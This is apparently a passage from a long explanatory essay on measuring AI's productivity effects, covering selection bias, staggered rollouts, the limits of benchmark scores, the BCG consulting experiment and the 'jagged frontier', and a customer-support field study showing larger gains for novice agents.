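Anyone with a company's records can run the same test. In the invented firm, comparing the output of future users and non-users in the month before the tool arrived would show the 2.4-task gap. An AI study that compares users with non-users without such a check deserves little weight, however many workers it covers.

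### What random assignment and staggered rollouts assume

Suppose the firm draws 50 names by lot and gives only those workers the tool. On average, the groups with and without the tool each have 25 keen workers and 25 others. The selection term therefore averages zero, whether or not anyone recorded keenness, and the expected difference in output between the groups is the true gain of one task.

This depends on several conditions that can fail in an office. Workers have to stay in their randomly assigned group. If a worker in the control group pays for a chatbot privately, the tool will look less useful than it is. One worker's tool must not change another's output, as it would if users passed good answers on to colleagues. Researchers must also measure everyone, or at least lose similar people from both groups. In the training program, 72% of the trainees and 68% of the controls completed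 the interview scheduled for the 27th month. LaLonde thought any resulting bias was probably small, but it could be larger in a study of a tool that drove the slowest workers to quit.

Companies often dislike withholding a tool from half their staff. They accept a staggered rollout more readily, since everybody gets the tool but some teams get it months before others. Researchers subtract the change in output among teams still waiting from the change among teams that already have the tool. This method is called difference-in-differences, and it produced the +$425 in LaLonde's results.

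Because the method compares changes, it removes any constant gap between the teams. In the invented firm, users' lead grew from 2.4 tasks before the tool arrived to 3.4 afterward, which gives the correct effect of one task. The method assumes that, without the tool, output in both groups would have changed by the same amount. This is a safe assumption if the company randomizes the order of the rollout. If managers choose the order, they may give the tool first to a team that has just had a bad quarter and was likely to recover anyway. Similarly, in job training, male trainees' earnings had roughly halved in the year before they enrolled, so some recovery was likely even if the program had no effect.

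The comparison also goes wrong if researchers compare teams that have just received the tool with teams that already had it. Suppose two teams each complete ten tasks per worker. Team A gets an AI tool in spring and rises to 11. In summer, the supplier upgrades the model so that the tool adds two tasks instead of one, and Team B gets it at the same time. Team B rises by two and Team A by one, so subtracting gives an effect of one task when the true effect is two. Researchers can avoid this by comparing only with teams that are still waiting, but no such teams remain once the last one has the tool.

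### A benchmark score has no worker, counterfactual or price

A benchmark is a kind of controlled comparison because every model faces the same tasks, so it is a good way to learn how much better one model is than another at those tasks. But the score measures what the model produces alone. In the notation of potential outcomes, it is therefore neither of the quantities in *Y*(1) − *Y*(0), which are what a worker produces with the model and without it.

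Benchmark scores also leave out the counterfactual, which is how staff would do without the model. Two models might each solve 60% of a set of problems, but one might solve the problems that staff already finish in minutes and the other the ones that staff usually give up on. An employer would pay far more for the second model.

Some arithmetic shows how loosely a score can be tied to a gain. Suppose that a task takes a worker *t* minutes, that a model gets it right with probability *p*, and that checking the model's answer takes *c* minutes. If the answer is wrong, the worker does the task from scratch. The expected time with the model is

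*c* + (1 − *p*) × *t*

which is shorter than *t* only if *c* is less than *p* × *t*. Take a one-hour task and a model that succeeds 80% of the time. If checking takes 15 minutes, the average falls to 27 minutes. If checking takes 50 minutes, as it might with a legal document that has to be right in every clause, the average rises to 62. The model's score is 80% in both cases. The time saved must then be worth more than the model costs to run, and a percentage of tasks solved contains no information about that cost.

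Economists who write about AI have applied this preference for causal evidence with some care. Baily and colleagues prefer field tests to benchmarks, whose external validity (how far the results hold for practical work) they consider unsettled. But they see even field tests as only "green shoots" of quantitative evidence, so they compare generative AI with the light bulb and the dynamo without putting a number on its future effect. In the later version of their paper, they also point to a proposal by Andreas Haupt and Erik Brynjolfsson for benchmarks that measure how well people and AI perform tasks jointly. Such benchmarks would include the worker, and if some of the people did the same tasks without AI, they would also provide a counterfactual, as a small experiment does.

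### Objections from inside economics

Leamer was one of the earliest economists to criticize randomized trials. He pointed out that random assignment balances the groups only on average, over many imaginary repetitions, and that any single draw can put most of the treated plots under the trees. In the invented firm, a trial with all 100 workers would typically miss the true gain by about 0.4 tasks, because one group would contain a few more keen workers than the other. With 20 workers, ten of them keen, the typical miss is 0.9 tasks, almost as large as the gain, and about one draw in eleven would make a helpful tool appear to reduce output.

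This is a fair warning about small trials of AI, but researchers can address the problem. They can measure each worker's output beforehand and randomly assign the tool separately among stronger and weaker workers, or have every worker do some tasks with the tool and some without it.

The best-known recent critics of randomized trials are Angus Deaton, who won the 2015 Nobel prize in economics, and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright. They stress that a single trial can be unbalanced, and argue that its result does not carry over to another setting unless we know something about why the treatment worked. The second objection is harder to answer for AI trials, because companies that volunteer are likely to be unusually interested in the technology and the tasks have to be ones that researchers can measure. In *AI and jobs* (2025), del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues found that more than 70%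 of the experiments they reviewed used simple, well-defined tasks. Benchmarks also lean toward clearly specified work, so the two kinds of evidence share this weakness.

In the same review, controlled trials of AI tools found productivity gains of about 20% to 60%, field experiments found 15% to 30%, and natural experiments generally found less. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suspect that gains are smaller in ordinary work because AI is difficult to fit into real organizations. However, the studies also differ in their tasks, workers and models, so the setting may not explain the whole pattern. The pattern is still a good reason not to apply a 50% gain from a controlled trial to a whole company.

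James Heckman, who shared the 2000 Nobel prize in economics, defended the older methods. Imbens and Xu report that he and Joseph Hotz responded to LaLonde in 1989 by proposing statistical tests to reject the worst estimates. The idea had limited influence because many estimates passed the tests and still disagreed with each other. Heckman has also argued that experiments answer narrow questions, because they typically measure the average effect of one version of a program and don't explain how the program produced it.

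Angrist and Pischke worry little about a related charge, that researchers now look for good answers instead of good questions, but it should worry people more when the subject is AI. A trial can measure what happens when some workers in an otherwise unchanged firm get a tool, but not what happens when firms redesign their work around the tool, when competitors do the same and prices fall, or when AI speeds up research itself. Nobody can give AI to one economy and withhold it from an identical one. Angrist and Pischke concede that research of this kind was still rare in macroeconomics, the field that studies whole economies. Whether AI is transformative is a question about a whole economy, so the best causal evidence covers only part of it.

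### When the treatment keeps improving

One point in Leamer's fertilizer example applies to AI more than to most programs economists study. Suppose a farmer randomly gives some plots a fixed dose of fertilizer and the others none. The farmer learns that this dose works better than none, but not what twice the dose would do, because infinitely many curves pass through two points and some of them bend downward. To choose among the curves, the farmer needs to test a third dose or use outside knowledge about plants.

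A sound trial of a 2024 assistant measures the effect of that assistant, and the result remains valid however good later models become. But forecasters want to know the effect of a model that nobody has tested, which is like predicting the effect of a higher dose than the trial used. Fields and workplaces also change in the meantime, so field results become less useful for forecasting as they age.

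The checking arithmetic suggests that the curve for AI can be far from straight. If checking takes 50 minutes of a one-hour task, using a model that is right 80% of the time loses two minutes on average. At 90% it saves four, and even a perfect model saves only ten. A modest rise in a benchmark score can turn a loss into a gain, while a further rise may add little unless workers stop checking. It is a mistake to read a negative trial result as a lasting fact about AI, or to expect gains at work to grow in proportion to scores.

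Larger trials would not solve this. Leamer imagined a roomful of volunteers measuring a coin with rulers. Filling three more rooms would halve the apparent error, but any fault common to all the rulers would remain, so it would be better to buy a micrometer. Similarly, a trial of 10,000 workers using one model would give a very precise estimate for a model that may soon be out of date. Five trials of 2,000 workers, each with a newer model and the same tasks, would give a less precise estimate for each model but a much better idea of the trend.

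Comparing users with non-users is also unreliable when AI is improving quickly, because the selection term changes as the tool spreads. Suppose a better model arrives at the invented firm and raises each user's output by two tasks a day instead of one. By now 90 of the 100 workers use it, and use no longer depends on enthusiasm. Users average 12 tasks a day and the ten non-users average 10. The gap has fallen from 3.4 tasks to 2 even though the true effect has doubled, so a manager tracking the gap would wrongly conclude that AI was becoming less useful.

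A company can measure the value of a model upgrade by giving the new model to a randomly chosen half of its staff and leaving the other half on the old one for a few weeks. The control group doesn't have to give up AI tools it relies on, and the experiment is quick to repeat with each release. Adding up the estimates would give an approximate trend, provided that the work stayed much the same from one comparison to the next.

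## The consulting experiment and the jagged frontier

In 2023 Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consulting firm, gave some of its consultants access to GPT-4, then the most capable model available, and compared their work with that of colleagues who had no AI. The consultants with GPT-4 did much better on one set of tasks, but they were more likely than their colleagues to get the answer wrong on another task that seemed about as hard. The researchers called this uneven boundary between what AI does well and what it does badly the "jagged frontier".

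Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) released the results as a working paper, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. *Organization Science* published a revised version (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) in March 2026, three years after GPT-4's release. The best-known figure, the average gain in quality, fell from over 40% in the working paper to 32% in the published version.

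### The consultants and their tasks

The 758 participants made up about 7% of BCG's consultants below management level. Most were early in their careers, and the firm accepts about 1% of applicants. Participants earned credit toward their annual bonus for taking part. The bottom 5% lost that credit, and supervisors heard about the top 20%, so the consultants had good reason to try.

Of the 758 consultants, 385 worked on developing a product and 373 on a business case. Each first did a similar task without AI, to measure their skill. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in writing prompts.

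The product developers had 90 minutes to invent a shoe for a neglected market and plan its launch. They worked through 18 tasks, such as proposing at least ten ideas, dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. The researchers had checked in advance that GPT-4 could produce useful answers from simple prompts.

The other consultants had an hour to advise a fictional company's chief executive on which brand had the most growth potential. They received a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but interview details pointed to a different brand than the spreadsheet did. The researchers started from the kind of case that BCG uses in job interviews and adjusted it until GPT-4 got it wrong when given the instructions and data. According to the working paper, it was difficult to find a task on which such skilled people would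 consistently beat the model.

### Gains in product development

Consultants without AI completed 82% of the 18 tasks, compared with 91% for those with GPT-4 and 93% for those who also had training. On average, the two groups with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks than the group without it. Everyone had to stay for the full 90 minutes, so the researchers measured speed by how long people took to reach the last question. That took about 84 minutes without AI, 61 with GPT-4 and 65 with GPT-4 and training, an average saving of 25.1% for the two GPT-4 groups. People who work faster get through more tasks in a fixed time, so adding the gains in speed and tasks completed would count part of the same gain twice.

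Graders scored the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing which consultants had used AI. The size of the gain depended heavily on who graded and what they were asked to grade.

| Graders and version | Gain with GPT-4 | Gain with GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|
| Two human graders per answer, 2023 working paper | 38% | 42.5% |
| Three business-school students per answer, 2026 journal version | 29.9% | 33.9% |
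| GPT-4, 2026 | 17.1% | 19.0% |
| Shoe-design experts, all 18 questions, 2026 | 35.9% | 38.9% |
| Shoe-design experts, creativity of single ideas, 2026 | 11.7% | 14.0% |

All five rows show a gain, so the improvement is very unlikely to come from one group of graders with odd tastes. However, the size of the percentages depends on where the grading scale starts. The average score in the journal version rose from about 4.4 to 5.8, a 32% gain. If the scale had run from 0 to 9 instead of 1 to 10, every score would have been a point lower and the same improvement would have been a 41% gain. Neither percentage measures how much more a client would pay for the work.

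*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) still cites the older numbers, which are quality gains of over 40%, and gains of 43% among weaker consultants and 17% among stronger ones. It cites the journal version for these figures, but they come from the working paper. The journal version shows the comparison by skill in a chart without percentages, although it still concludes that weaker consultants gained more.

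That conclusion may be right, but this comparison exaggerates it. The researchers divided consultants into halves by their scores on the initial task, then compared each half's later scores with its own earlier ones. Some people in the bottom half had scored below their usual level and would have improved anyway. In the journal version's statistical model, consultants who were one point apart on the initial task were only about 0.17 points apart on the main one.

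Suppose the weaker half averaged 3.5 on the initial task and the stronger half 4.5, and that AI added 1.4 points to everyone's score on the main task. With such a weak link between scores on the two tasks, the halves would average about 5.7 and 5.9 on the main task. The weaker half would appear to have gained about 60% and the stronger half about 30%, even though AI had helped them equally. A better test would compare weaker consultants who had AI with equally weak consultants who did not.

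According to the working paper, GPT-4 also made the ideas more alike. This could matter a lot to a firm that asks many people for ideas in the hope of getting an unusual one, though it matters little to a consultant who needs only one decent proposal.

### More wrong answers on the business case

On the business case, 84% of consultants without AI recommended the right brand, compared with 71% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had training. The average drop across the two GPT-4 groups was 19 percentage points. The journal's abstract gives this as "19% less likely", which understates the relative drop of about 23% (19 points out of 84). The share of wrong answers more than doubled, from about 16% to 35%.

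Surprisingly, training seemed to make things worse, though it was supposed to help people use the tool well. The gap between the two AI groups is only weakly significant (p = 0.08), so it may be partly due to chance. But the trained group finished fastest, taking 30% less time than consultants without AI, compared with 18% less for those who had GPT-4 alone. The training may have made them more confident in the model without teaching them when to doubt it.

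Graders also scored how clear, coherent and persuasive each recommendation was, without knowing which brand was right. GPT-4 raised these scores by 18%, or 25% with training, and it helped whether consultants had chosen the right brand or the wrong one. Wrong recommendations written with AI scored about 7 out of 10, while correct ones written without it scored about 6. Only about 20 consultants without AI chose the wrong brand, so the estimated effect on wrong answers is rough. Still, a manager who judged recommendations by how well they were argued would often have preferred a wrong one written with AI to a correct one written without it.

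The working paper called this measure "recommendation quality". The journal version renamed it "subjective coherence quality", which is clumsier but more accurate.

### A job that mixes both kinds of task

Most jobs include some tasks that AI does well and others that it does badly. Suppose a consultant has 100 one-hour tasks, and that the product development results apply to every task within GPT-4's abilities and the business case results to every task beyond them. Using GPT-4 for everything would save about 25 hours whatever the mix, because it reduced working time by 25% on product development and 24% on the business case. But it would also add 19 wrong answers for every 100 tasks beyond the model's abilities.

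| Illustrative share of tasks beyond the frontier | Extra wrong answers if AI does everything | Cost per extra error that would cancel the time saved | Time saved if AI does only the suitable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9 | 13 hours | 22.5 hours |
| 30% | 5.7 | 4.4 hours | 17.5 hours |
| 50% | 9.5 | 2.6 hours | 12.5 hours |

If only a tenth of the tasks are unsuitable, using AI for everything could be worthwhile as long as each error takes less than 13 hours to fix. But a consultant who knew which tasks were unsuitable, and did those without AI, would do better still. On a single unsuitable one-hour task, GPT-4 saves about 15 minutes and adds a 19% chance of error. Using it there is worthwhile only if an error takes less than about 1.3 hours to fix, and bad advice to a chief executive would normally do far more harm than that.

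The calculation slightly understates the benefit of AI because it leaves out the higher quality of the product-development work. It may also overstate the benefit because it treats the tasks as independent. In a real project, the consultants would choose the brand first, and if they chose the wrong one, even an excellent marketing plan written with GPT-4 might be of little use.

### Why workers cannot see the boundary

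The consultants with GPT-4 could have ignored its answer on the business case and done as well as the group without AI. They did worse because they did not know when to ignore it. GPT-4 saved about as much time on the business case as on product development and improved the writing on both, so no one could have told from the speed or the quality of the writing that something was wrong.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of this problem, describes AI's errors as "local" and "opaque", meaning that they cluster in certain places and users can't easily tell where. Suppose an assistant can do 90 of 100 one-hour tasks correctly, and checking an answer takes 15 minutes. If the worker knows which ten tasks it will get wrong, she can do those herself in ten hours and leave the rest to the assistant. If she doesn't know, she has to spend 25 hours checking all the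 answers and another ten redoing the failures. The assistant is right 90% of the time in both cases, but it saves her 25 more hours when she knows where it fails.

A benchmark score is an average over many tasks, so workers can't tell from it which tasks a model does badly. They tend to guess based on what they know about people. We would expect a colleague who writes a brilliant market analysis to be able to combine a spreadsheet with some interview notes, but the same inference is unreliable for a model.

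Workers can rely on AI too much or too little. The evidence of over-reliance is strong. Besides the wrong answers themselves, the working paper reports that consultants who did badly with AI tended to adopt its output without questioning it much. The evidence of under-use is thinner, because 97.6% of those given GPT-4 used it at least once. On the product development tasks, people who copied more of the model's output got better grades, which suggests that some of those who rewrote it lost part of the gain. The training also led people to copy more, which would help on these tasks and hurt on the business case. That may be why the trained group did best on the product development tasks and worst on the business case.

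### Centaurs, cyborgs and self-automators

The working paper also looked at how people who still got the business case right used GPT-4. Some, whom the researchers called Centaurs, divided the work, giving some steps to the model and doing others themselves. Others, called Cyborgs, worked with it continuously, for instance by starting a sentence and letting the model finish it. The journal version leaves this analysis out and refers readers to separate work.

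*Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026), a later article by four members of the wider research team, adds a group called Self-Automators, who handed nearly everything over to AI. According to AllMind's summary of the same title, about 60% of 244 consultants were Cyborgs, 14% were Centaurs and 27% were Self-Automators. The number of people who did the business case with AI was also 244. The Centaurs were the most accurate and the Self-Automators the fastest.

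The experiment does not show that training everyone to work like a Centaur would improve accuracy. Although the trial was randomized, the consultants chose their own way of working, so the selection problem remains. People with a better grasp of the case may have kept the analysis for themselves because they could already see the answer. Only a trial that randomly assigned ways of working could show whether the method itself improves accuracy.

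### How far to trust the result

The study's biggest weakness is that it included only one task beyond the frontier, which the researchers designed so that GPT-4 would fail. The result shows that such tasks exist and that skilled people can be misled on them, but not how common they are, so the study can't supply the share of unsuitable tasks in my table. The researchers acknowledge that relying on a single task is an inherent limitation. Their preregistration, the plan they filed before the experiment, also did not include the idea of a jagged frontier or describe the tasks in detail.

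By contrast, the researchers chose the product-development tasks partly because GPT-4 handled them well, so the 32% gain on them is probably not a good estimate for consulting as a whole. The case for taking the tasks seriously is that they resemble real work. Eleven senior BCG partners and managing directors confirmed that the tasks test skills that matter for hiring and promotion, and a shoe executive said they covered nearly all of his company's process. Even so, no client received the work, and the participants worked alone for at most 90 minutes.

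BCG is also an unusual employer. A consultant in the weaker half of this sample would perform strongly in most offices, so the study provides little evidence about people with much less skill. BCG pays for good work within an agreed deadline and doesn't reward finishing early. The researchers warn that results could differ where speed earns money, as in a call center. Three of the nine authors worked at BCG, which collected the data, and another advised the firm, according to the working paper. Preregistering the main outcomes limits the room for bias, but a replication at another company would be more reassuring.

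The product-development results depend most on human graders, because those tasks had no right answer, and AI writing might impress graders more than it deserves. The researchers found that adjusting for spelling and grammar barely changed the results, and the design experts, who knew about shoes, found gains at least as large across all the questions. Fluent prose alone is therefore unlikely to have misled the graders. This objection does not apply to the business case, where the main measure was whether the answer was right.

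### Whether the boundary has moved since

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of how the boundary moves. AI progress could come in "crashing waves", with models going from nearly always failing at a group of tasks to nearly always succeeding within a short time, or as a "rising tide", with success improving gradually across many tasks at once. The researchers gave 41 models realistic examples of more than 6,000 work tasks from a U.S. government database, and experienced workers rated the answers from 1 to 9. A score of 7 meant that a manager would accept the work without edits.

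The results looked much more like a rising tide, with newer models improving by about the same amount on short and long tasks. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the success rate of leading models on tasks of about 90 minutes rose from 60% to 70%. Making a task ten times as long lowered the chance of success by only about 6.6 percentage points, a smaller effect than in METR's time-horizon data.

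The boundary was still uneven. Success rates ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in the text-based parts of installation, maintenance and repair. A smooth average can also hide sudden changes in particular tasks. If a hundred tasks each went from failure to success in a different month, the average would climb steadily, but the worker responsible for any one of them would see a jump.

The BCG experiment helps to explain two other limits of the study. The researchers used GPT-4 to choose tasks on which AI could save at least 10% of the time, which mostly excluded tasks that it seemed unable to help with. The ratings also depend on evaluators noticing mistakes. At BCG, graders who didn't know the right answer gave good marks to wrong recommendations, and Mertens and colleagues' evaluators may have accepted some answers with similar hidden faults.

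Other recent work also finds fast but uneven progress. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) cites a safety report that found leading systems excel in difficult fields but still fail at some kinds of counting and spatial reasoning. Physical work lags much further behind. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites this year's Stanford AI Index, which found that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. More computation doesn't always help. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists earlier studies in which larger models did worse on certain benchmarks, or models became less accurate when they spent longer reasoning.

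Training methods may keep the boundary uneven. Andrej Karpathy, an AI developer whom Dell'Acqua and colleagues quote, argues that capabilities "spike" near subjects where developers can train models on automatically checked answers. If he is correct, models should keep improving faster at mathematics and coding than at work like the BCG case, which requires judging which evidence to believe. Benchmarks also concentrate on checkable subjects, so their scores would become a worse guide to performance on other work.

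But newer models may be able to help with tasks like the BCG case. In late 2025 Cruces and colleagues gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a business problem that required them to combine several sources of information, diagnose what had gone wrong and propose a solution. Access to an assistant built on GPT-4.1, a later model, raised scores by 0.83 standard deviations for people with more education and by 1.24 for those with less. These are large gains on a task similar in form to the one that misled the consultants. However, this task wasn't designed to defeat the model and the participants weren't elite consultants, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the newer model.

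*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) recommends retesting any claim that AI can't do something whenever a new model comes out. For the BCG case, this would mean giving the same spreadsheet and interviews to new consultants, some with a current model and some without. The group without AI would be essential, because even a model that can solve the case on its own might not help consultants, who already got it right 84% of the time without AI.

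## The customer-support rollout and the finding that novices gain most

More than 1,600 customer-support agents at an American software company used an AI assistant for months while helping real customers, whereas the BCG consultants worked on invented assignments for at most 90 minutes. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) found that the assistant raised the number of issues agents resolved per hour by 15% on average. New and weaker agents gained far more, while the best agents gained almost nothing.

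The main evidence comes from a staggered rollout, in which agents got the tool at different times, rather than a randomized controlled trial. People still often quote Brynjolfsson and colleagues' 2023 working paper, which put the average productivity gain at 14% and the gain for novices at 34%, slightly different from the figures in the published version.

### The company and its assistant

The company sells business software to small and medium-sized American firms. Its agents, most of them in the Philippines, answer technical questions by chat. A typical chat takes about 40 minutes, and agents spend most of that time working out what is wrong. Managers estimated that bonuses for speed and for solving problems made up 20% to 40% of an agent's pay.

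The assistant ran on a version of GPT-3, an early model in the same OpenAI family as the consultants' GPT-4. Its supplier trained it further on the company's past chats, labeled by how long they took and whether the agent had solved the problem, and gave extra weight to chats by top performers. During chats, the assistant suggested replies and links to the company's technical documents. Only the agent saw these suggestions and could use, edit or ignore them. The assistant made no suggestions on topics where it had too little training data.

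The data cover 3 million chats by 5,172 agents. Of these agents, 1,636 got the assistant and handled 1.2 million chats after they did.

### From a raw gap to an estimated effect

The rollout took place mainly in the fall of 2020 and the following winter. The supplier had only two trainers, who taught agents in small three-hour sessions, and the company's budget limited the number of users. Managers tried to avoid disrupting service by sending members of the same team to different sessions. On average, 5% of a team's active agents had the tool in October 2020 and 70% had it in January 2021, so agents with the tool could usually be compared with colleagues without it.

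The estimated gain depends on what the researchers adjust for.

| Comparison | Extra issues resolved per hour |
|---|---|
| Agents with the tool against agents who never got it, no adjustment | 0.8 |
| Before and after the tool, adjusted for month and location | 0.47 |
| Also adjusted for each agent's usual output | 0.37 |
| Also adjusted for months on the job | 0.30 |
| As above, using the date the tool first reached the agent's team | 0.55 |

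Agents with the tool resolved 2.5 issues an hour, compared with 1.7 for agents who never got it. But future users were resolving 2.0 an hour before they had the tool, so part of the gap came from selection. Experience also affects the comparison, because agents improve quickly in their first months with or without AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' preferred estimate is that the tool added 0.30 issues an hour, or 15% of users' earlier rate.

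The main weakness is that managers chose who got the tool first, which could have inflated the estimate. To check this, the researchers replaced each agent's own start date with the date the tool first reached the agent's company, office and team. This gave a larger estimate, so favoritism probably did not create the gain. The gap between the two estimates also means that the uncertainty is wider than the preferred estimate's statistical margin of about 0.24 to 0.37.

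The researchers also ran a randomized pilot with about 50 agents in August 2020. They had no data on its control group, so they compared the agents who got the tool with everyone who had not. The results were similar, but with only about 25 treated agents, the pilot adds modest support.

The gain came mostly from speed. Chats became 3.7 minutes shorter, and agents handled about 15% more of them per hour, partly by dealing with several at once. The share of problems they solved rose by a statistically insignificant 1.3 percentage points, and customer satisfaction in surveys did not change. Some subcontractors did not record quality consistently, so the main outcome is available for only 56% of the monthly records that include speed.

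### Gains by skill and experience

To measure skill, Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked agents on speed, problem solving and customer satisfaction over three months, then divided them into fifths. The weakest fifth resolved 0.5 more issues an hour with the assistant, a 36% gain, which implies a starting rate of about 1.4. The strongest fifth showed no significant change in output, and their problem solving and customer satisfaction fell slightly.

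The pattern by experience was similar. With the assistant, agents in their first month resolved 0.7 more issues an hour, while those with more than a year on the job did not improve. New agents who had the assistant from the start were resolving 2.5 issues an hour after two months, a level that agents without it took eight to ten months to reach.

As in the consulting study, part of the weakest group's gain may have been recovery from a bad spell. Averaging over three months reduces this risk. The researchers also found that output rose among weak, middling and strong agents after the tool arrived, whereas a return to normal would have pulled the strong ones down. But a tool that helped everyone equally could produce the same pattern if some weak agents were also recovering from a bad spell. The results by experience are more convincing because an agent's hiring date doesn't depend on a lucky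 or unlucky month.

### Customers' behavior and staff turnover

Support agents often deal with angry customers. The researchers used a language model to score the tone of messages from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). Customers' average score rose by 0.18, or half a standard deviation, and their requests to speak to a manager fell by almost a quarter. The agents' own tone barely changed, but it was already very positive.

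The assistant also seems to have kept new staff from leaving. Among agents with less than six months' experience, the share who left was about 10 percentage points lower with the tool, from a base of 25%. This could be valuable, since industry estimates suggest that 60% of contact-center agents leave each year and that replacing each one costs an American employer $10,000 to $20,000. The evidence on turnover is weaker than the evidence on speed, because an agent leaves only once and the researchers couldn't compare the same agent with and without the tool. The company may also have given the tool to people it expected to stay.

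### Spreading the habits of the best agents

Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the assistant learned what good agents do from their past chats and suggested it to other agents. For example, top agents ask more questions before offering a solution, which keeps them from solving the wrong problem. This would explain why weak agents gained most, since the best agents mainly got suggestions to do what they already did.

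Several findings support this explanation. Agents followed 38% of the suggestions on average. Those who followed the fewest in their first month gained about 10%, and those who followed the most gained close to 25%. However, agents chose how closely to follow the suggestions, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

The assistant also seems to have made agents write more alike. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the similarity between strong and weak agents' messages rose from 0.55 to 0.61. For comparison, messages by the same agent in different months scored 0.67. Weak agents changed their writing more than strong ones did. The researchers treat this as only suggestive, because a change in customers' questions could also change what agents write.

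Software outages suggest that agents learned something from the assistant. The assistant occasionally stopped working for anything from a few minutes to a few hours. If agents had only been copying its suggestions, they should have slowed to their old speed during these outages. Instead, their chats were still roughly 15% to 25% shorter than before they had the tool. Agents with only a month's exposure showed little of this improvement, while those with three months' exposure were clearly faster. The benefit appeared only among agents who had followed the suggestions closely. Outages were rare, though, so the estimates are imprecise, and the researchers could see only how long these chats lasted, not whether the agents solved the problems.

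The size of the gain also varied by topic. Chats became about 10% shorter on the most common topics, such as payroll and account access, 14% shorter on moderately rare ones, and 11% shorter on the rarest. Agents already knew how to handle common problems, while the assistant had little training data on the rarest ones. Among equally common topics, agents gained most on those they had seldom seen themselves. The gain therefore depended on how much better the tool was than a particular agent at a particular problem.

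Over time, the top agents followed more of the assistant's suggestions, even though their own work got slightly worse. If they stop inventing better answers, later versions of the assistant will have less to learn from. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of this during the study, but suggest that companies may eventually need to pay people for the training data they produce.

### The writing experiment

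*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023) used random assignment, which the customer-support study mostly lacked. In the final version, 453 college-educated professionals did writing tasks suited to their occupations and were paid more for good work. A random half got access to ChatGPT. On average, they took 40% less time than the others, and the quality of their work was 18% higher. The gap between stronger and weaker writers narrowed.

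Taking 40% less time means producing about 67% more per hour, a gain more than four times the one in customer support. Writing from a short brief is probably close to an ideal task for a chatbot, since participants did not need to know a company's products or question a confused customer. According to Marginal Revolution's *Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang on the productivity effects of LLMs* (2023), people who had used ChatGPT in the experiment were twice as likely as the others to report using it at work two weeks later.

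Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that gains for weaker workers in such experiments may reflect "passive pasting", in which people submit the model's answer unchanged. The quality of their work would then become more equal because they were all submitting similar text. An employer would still benefit, but the gains would be a step toward automating the task rather than evidence that workers had learned to do it better.

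### Education gaps and what remains without AI

In Cruces and colleagues' experiment in Argentina, AI raised the scores of less educated people more than those of more educated people. Without AI, participants who had completed more than half of a college or technical degree scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than those with less education. AI reduced the gap by about three-quarters, to 0.14. The less educated group with AI outscored the more educated group without it. Grouping people by education, like grouping them by hiring date, doesn't single out those who recently had bad luck, so recovery from bad luck can't explain the result.

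Among participants who used the assistant, 64% copied AI text in full into their answers. The researchers then took the assistant away and asked everyone to explain the root cause of the problem they had just worked on and answer two multiple-choice questions. Less educated participants who had used AI did slightly better than those who hadn't, by 0.17 standard deviations, while more educated participants showed no significant difference. On average, using AI didn't leave people worse off once it was gone, but the advantage of education partly returned, with a gap of 0.20.

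Spending longer on the task seems to have helped participants remember more. Among those who got a lot of help, slower workers did no better than faster ones on the main task but scored about 0.67 standard deviations higher on the later questions. Participants chose how long to spend, so this doesn't prove that slowing down would help everyone. The study also measured memory a few minutes later, while the outage evidence covers months of work.

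### Where weaker workers don't gain most

Coupé and Wu (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity*, combined the results of 45 studies. Of the 26 that compared types of workers, 16 found that people with less skill or experience gained most. In six, who gained most depended on the outcome measured, and four found that strong performers gained most or that everyone gained about equally. Their preferred estimate of the average gain is 17%, close to the customer-support result. One of their corrections for publication bias, the tendency of striking results to be published more often, reduced the average to about 7%.

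Studies of programmers conflict on who gains most from AI. Cruces and colleagues cite three field experiments, with 4,867 developers in total, in which an AI coding assistant increased completed tasks by 26% and helped less experienced developers most. They also cite an analysis of more than 160,000 developers that found the gains concentrated among experienced ones. In a field experiment with Kenyan entrepreneurs, an AI business adviser had no significant average effect on revenue or profit, but it helped those who had been doing well and hurt those who had been doing badly.

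A plausible explanation is that weaker workers gain most when the AI can supply a good answer and the worker can soon see whether it works. A support agent can try a suggested reply and see how the customer responds. An entrepreneur must decide which advice suits the business and may wait months for the result, so good judgment matters more. This would fit del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' finding that novices tend to benefit more on simple tasks, while the evidence on complex tasks is mixed. But nobody has tested this explanation across all these settings.

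Results differ even within customer support. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at Alibaba in China, found that AI improved agents' interactions with customers but not how well they resolved the underlying problems, and that it disrupted the work of top agents. The assistant in the American study handled long technical questions from businesses, which may have left more room for good advice to help. In both studies the best agents had little to gain, but the Alibaba result makes it risky to assume a 15% gain elsewhere in the industry.

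In the experiments, researchers decided who had access to AI, but outside them workers may choose whether to use it. A Danish survey study, *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, found that uneven use widened the gaps between workers. AI could therefore help weaker workers most when they use it and still increase inequality if stronger workers are more likely to use it.

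### Why economists trust the study, and its limits

Economists find the customer-support study persuasive because it measures paid work over several months and estimates what the same agents would have done without the tool. The gain appeared in the first month and lasted to the end of the data. Agents who got the tool early and those who got it late had similar gains, and several statistical methods designed for staggered rollouts gave similar estimates. Coupé and Wu note that the economist Daron Acemoglu based his 2024 estimate of AI's cost savings on an average from just two studies, this one and Noy and Zhang's.

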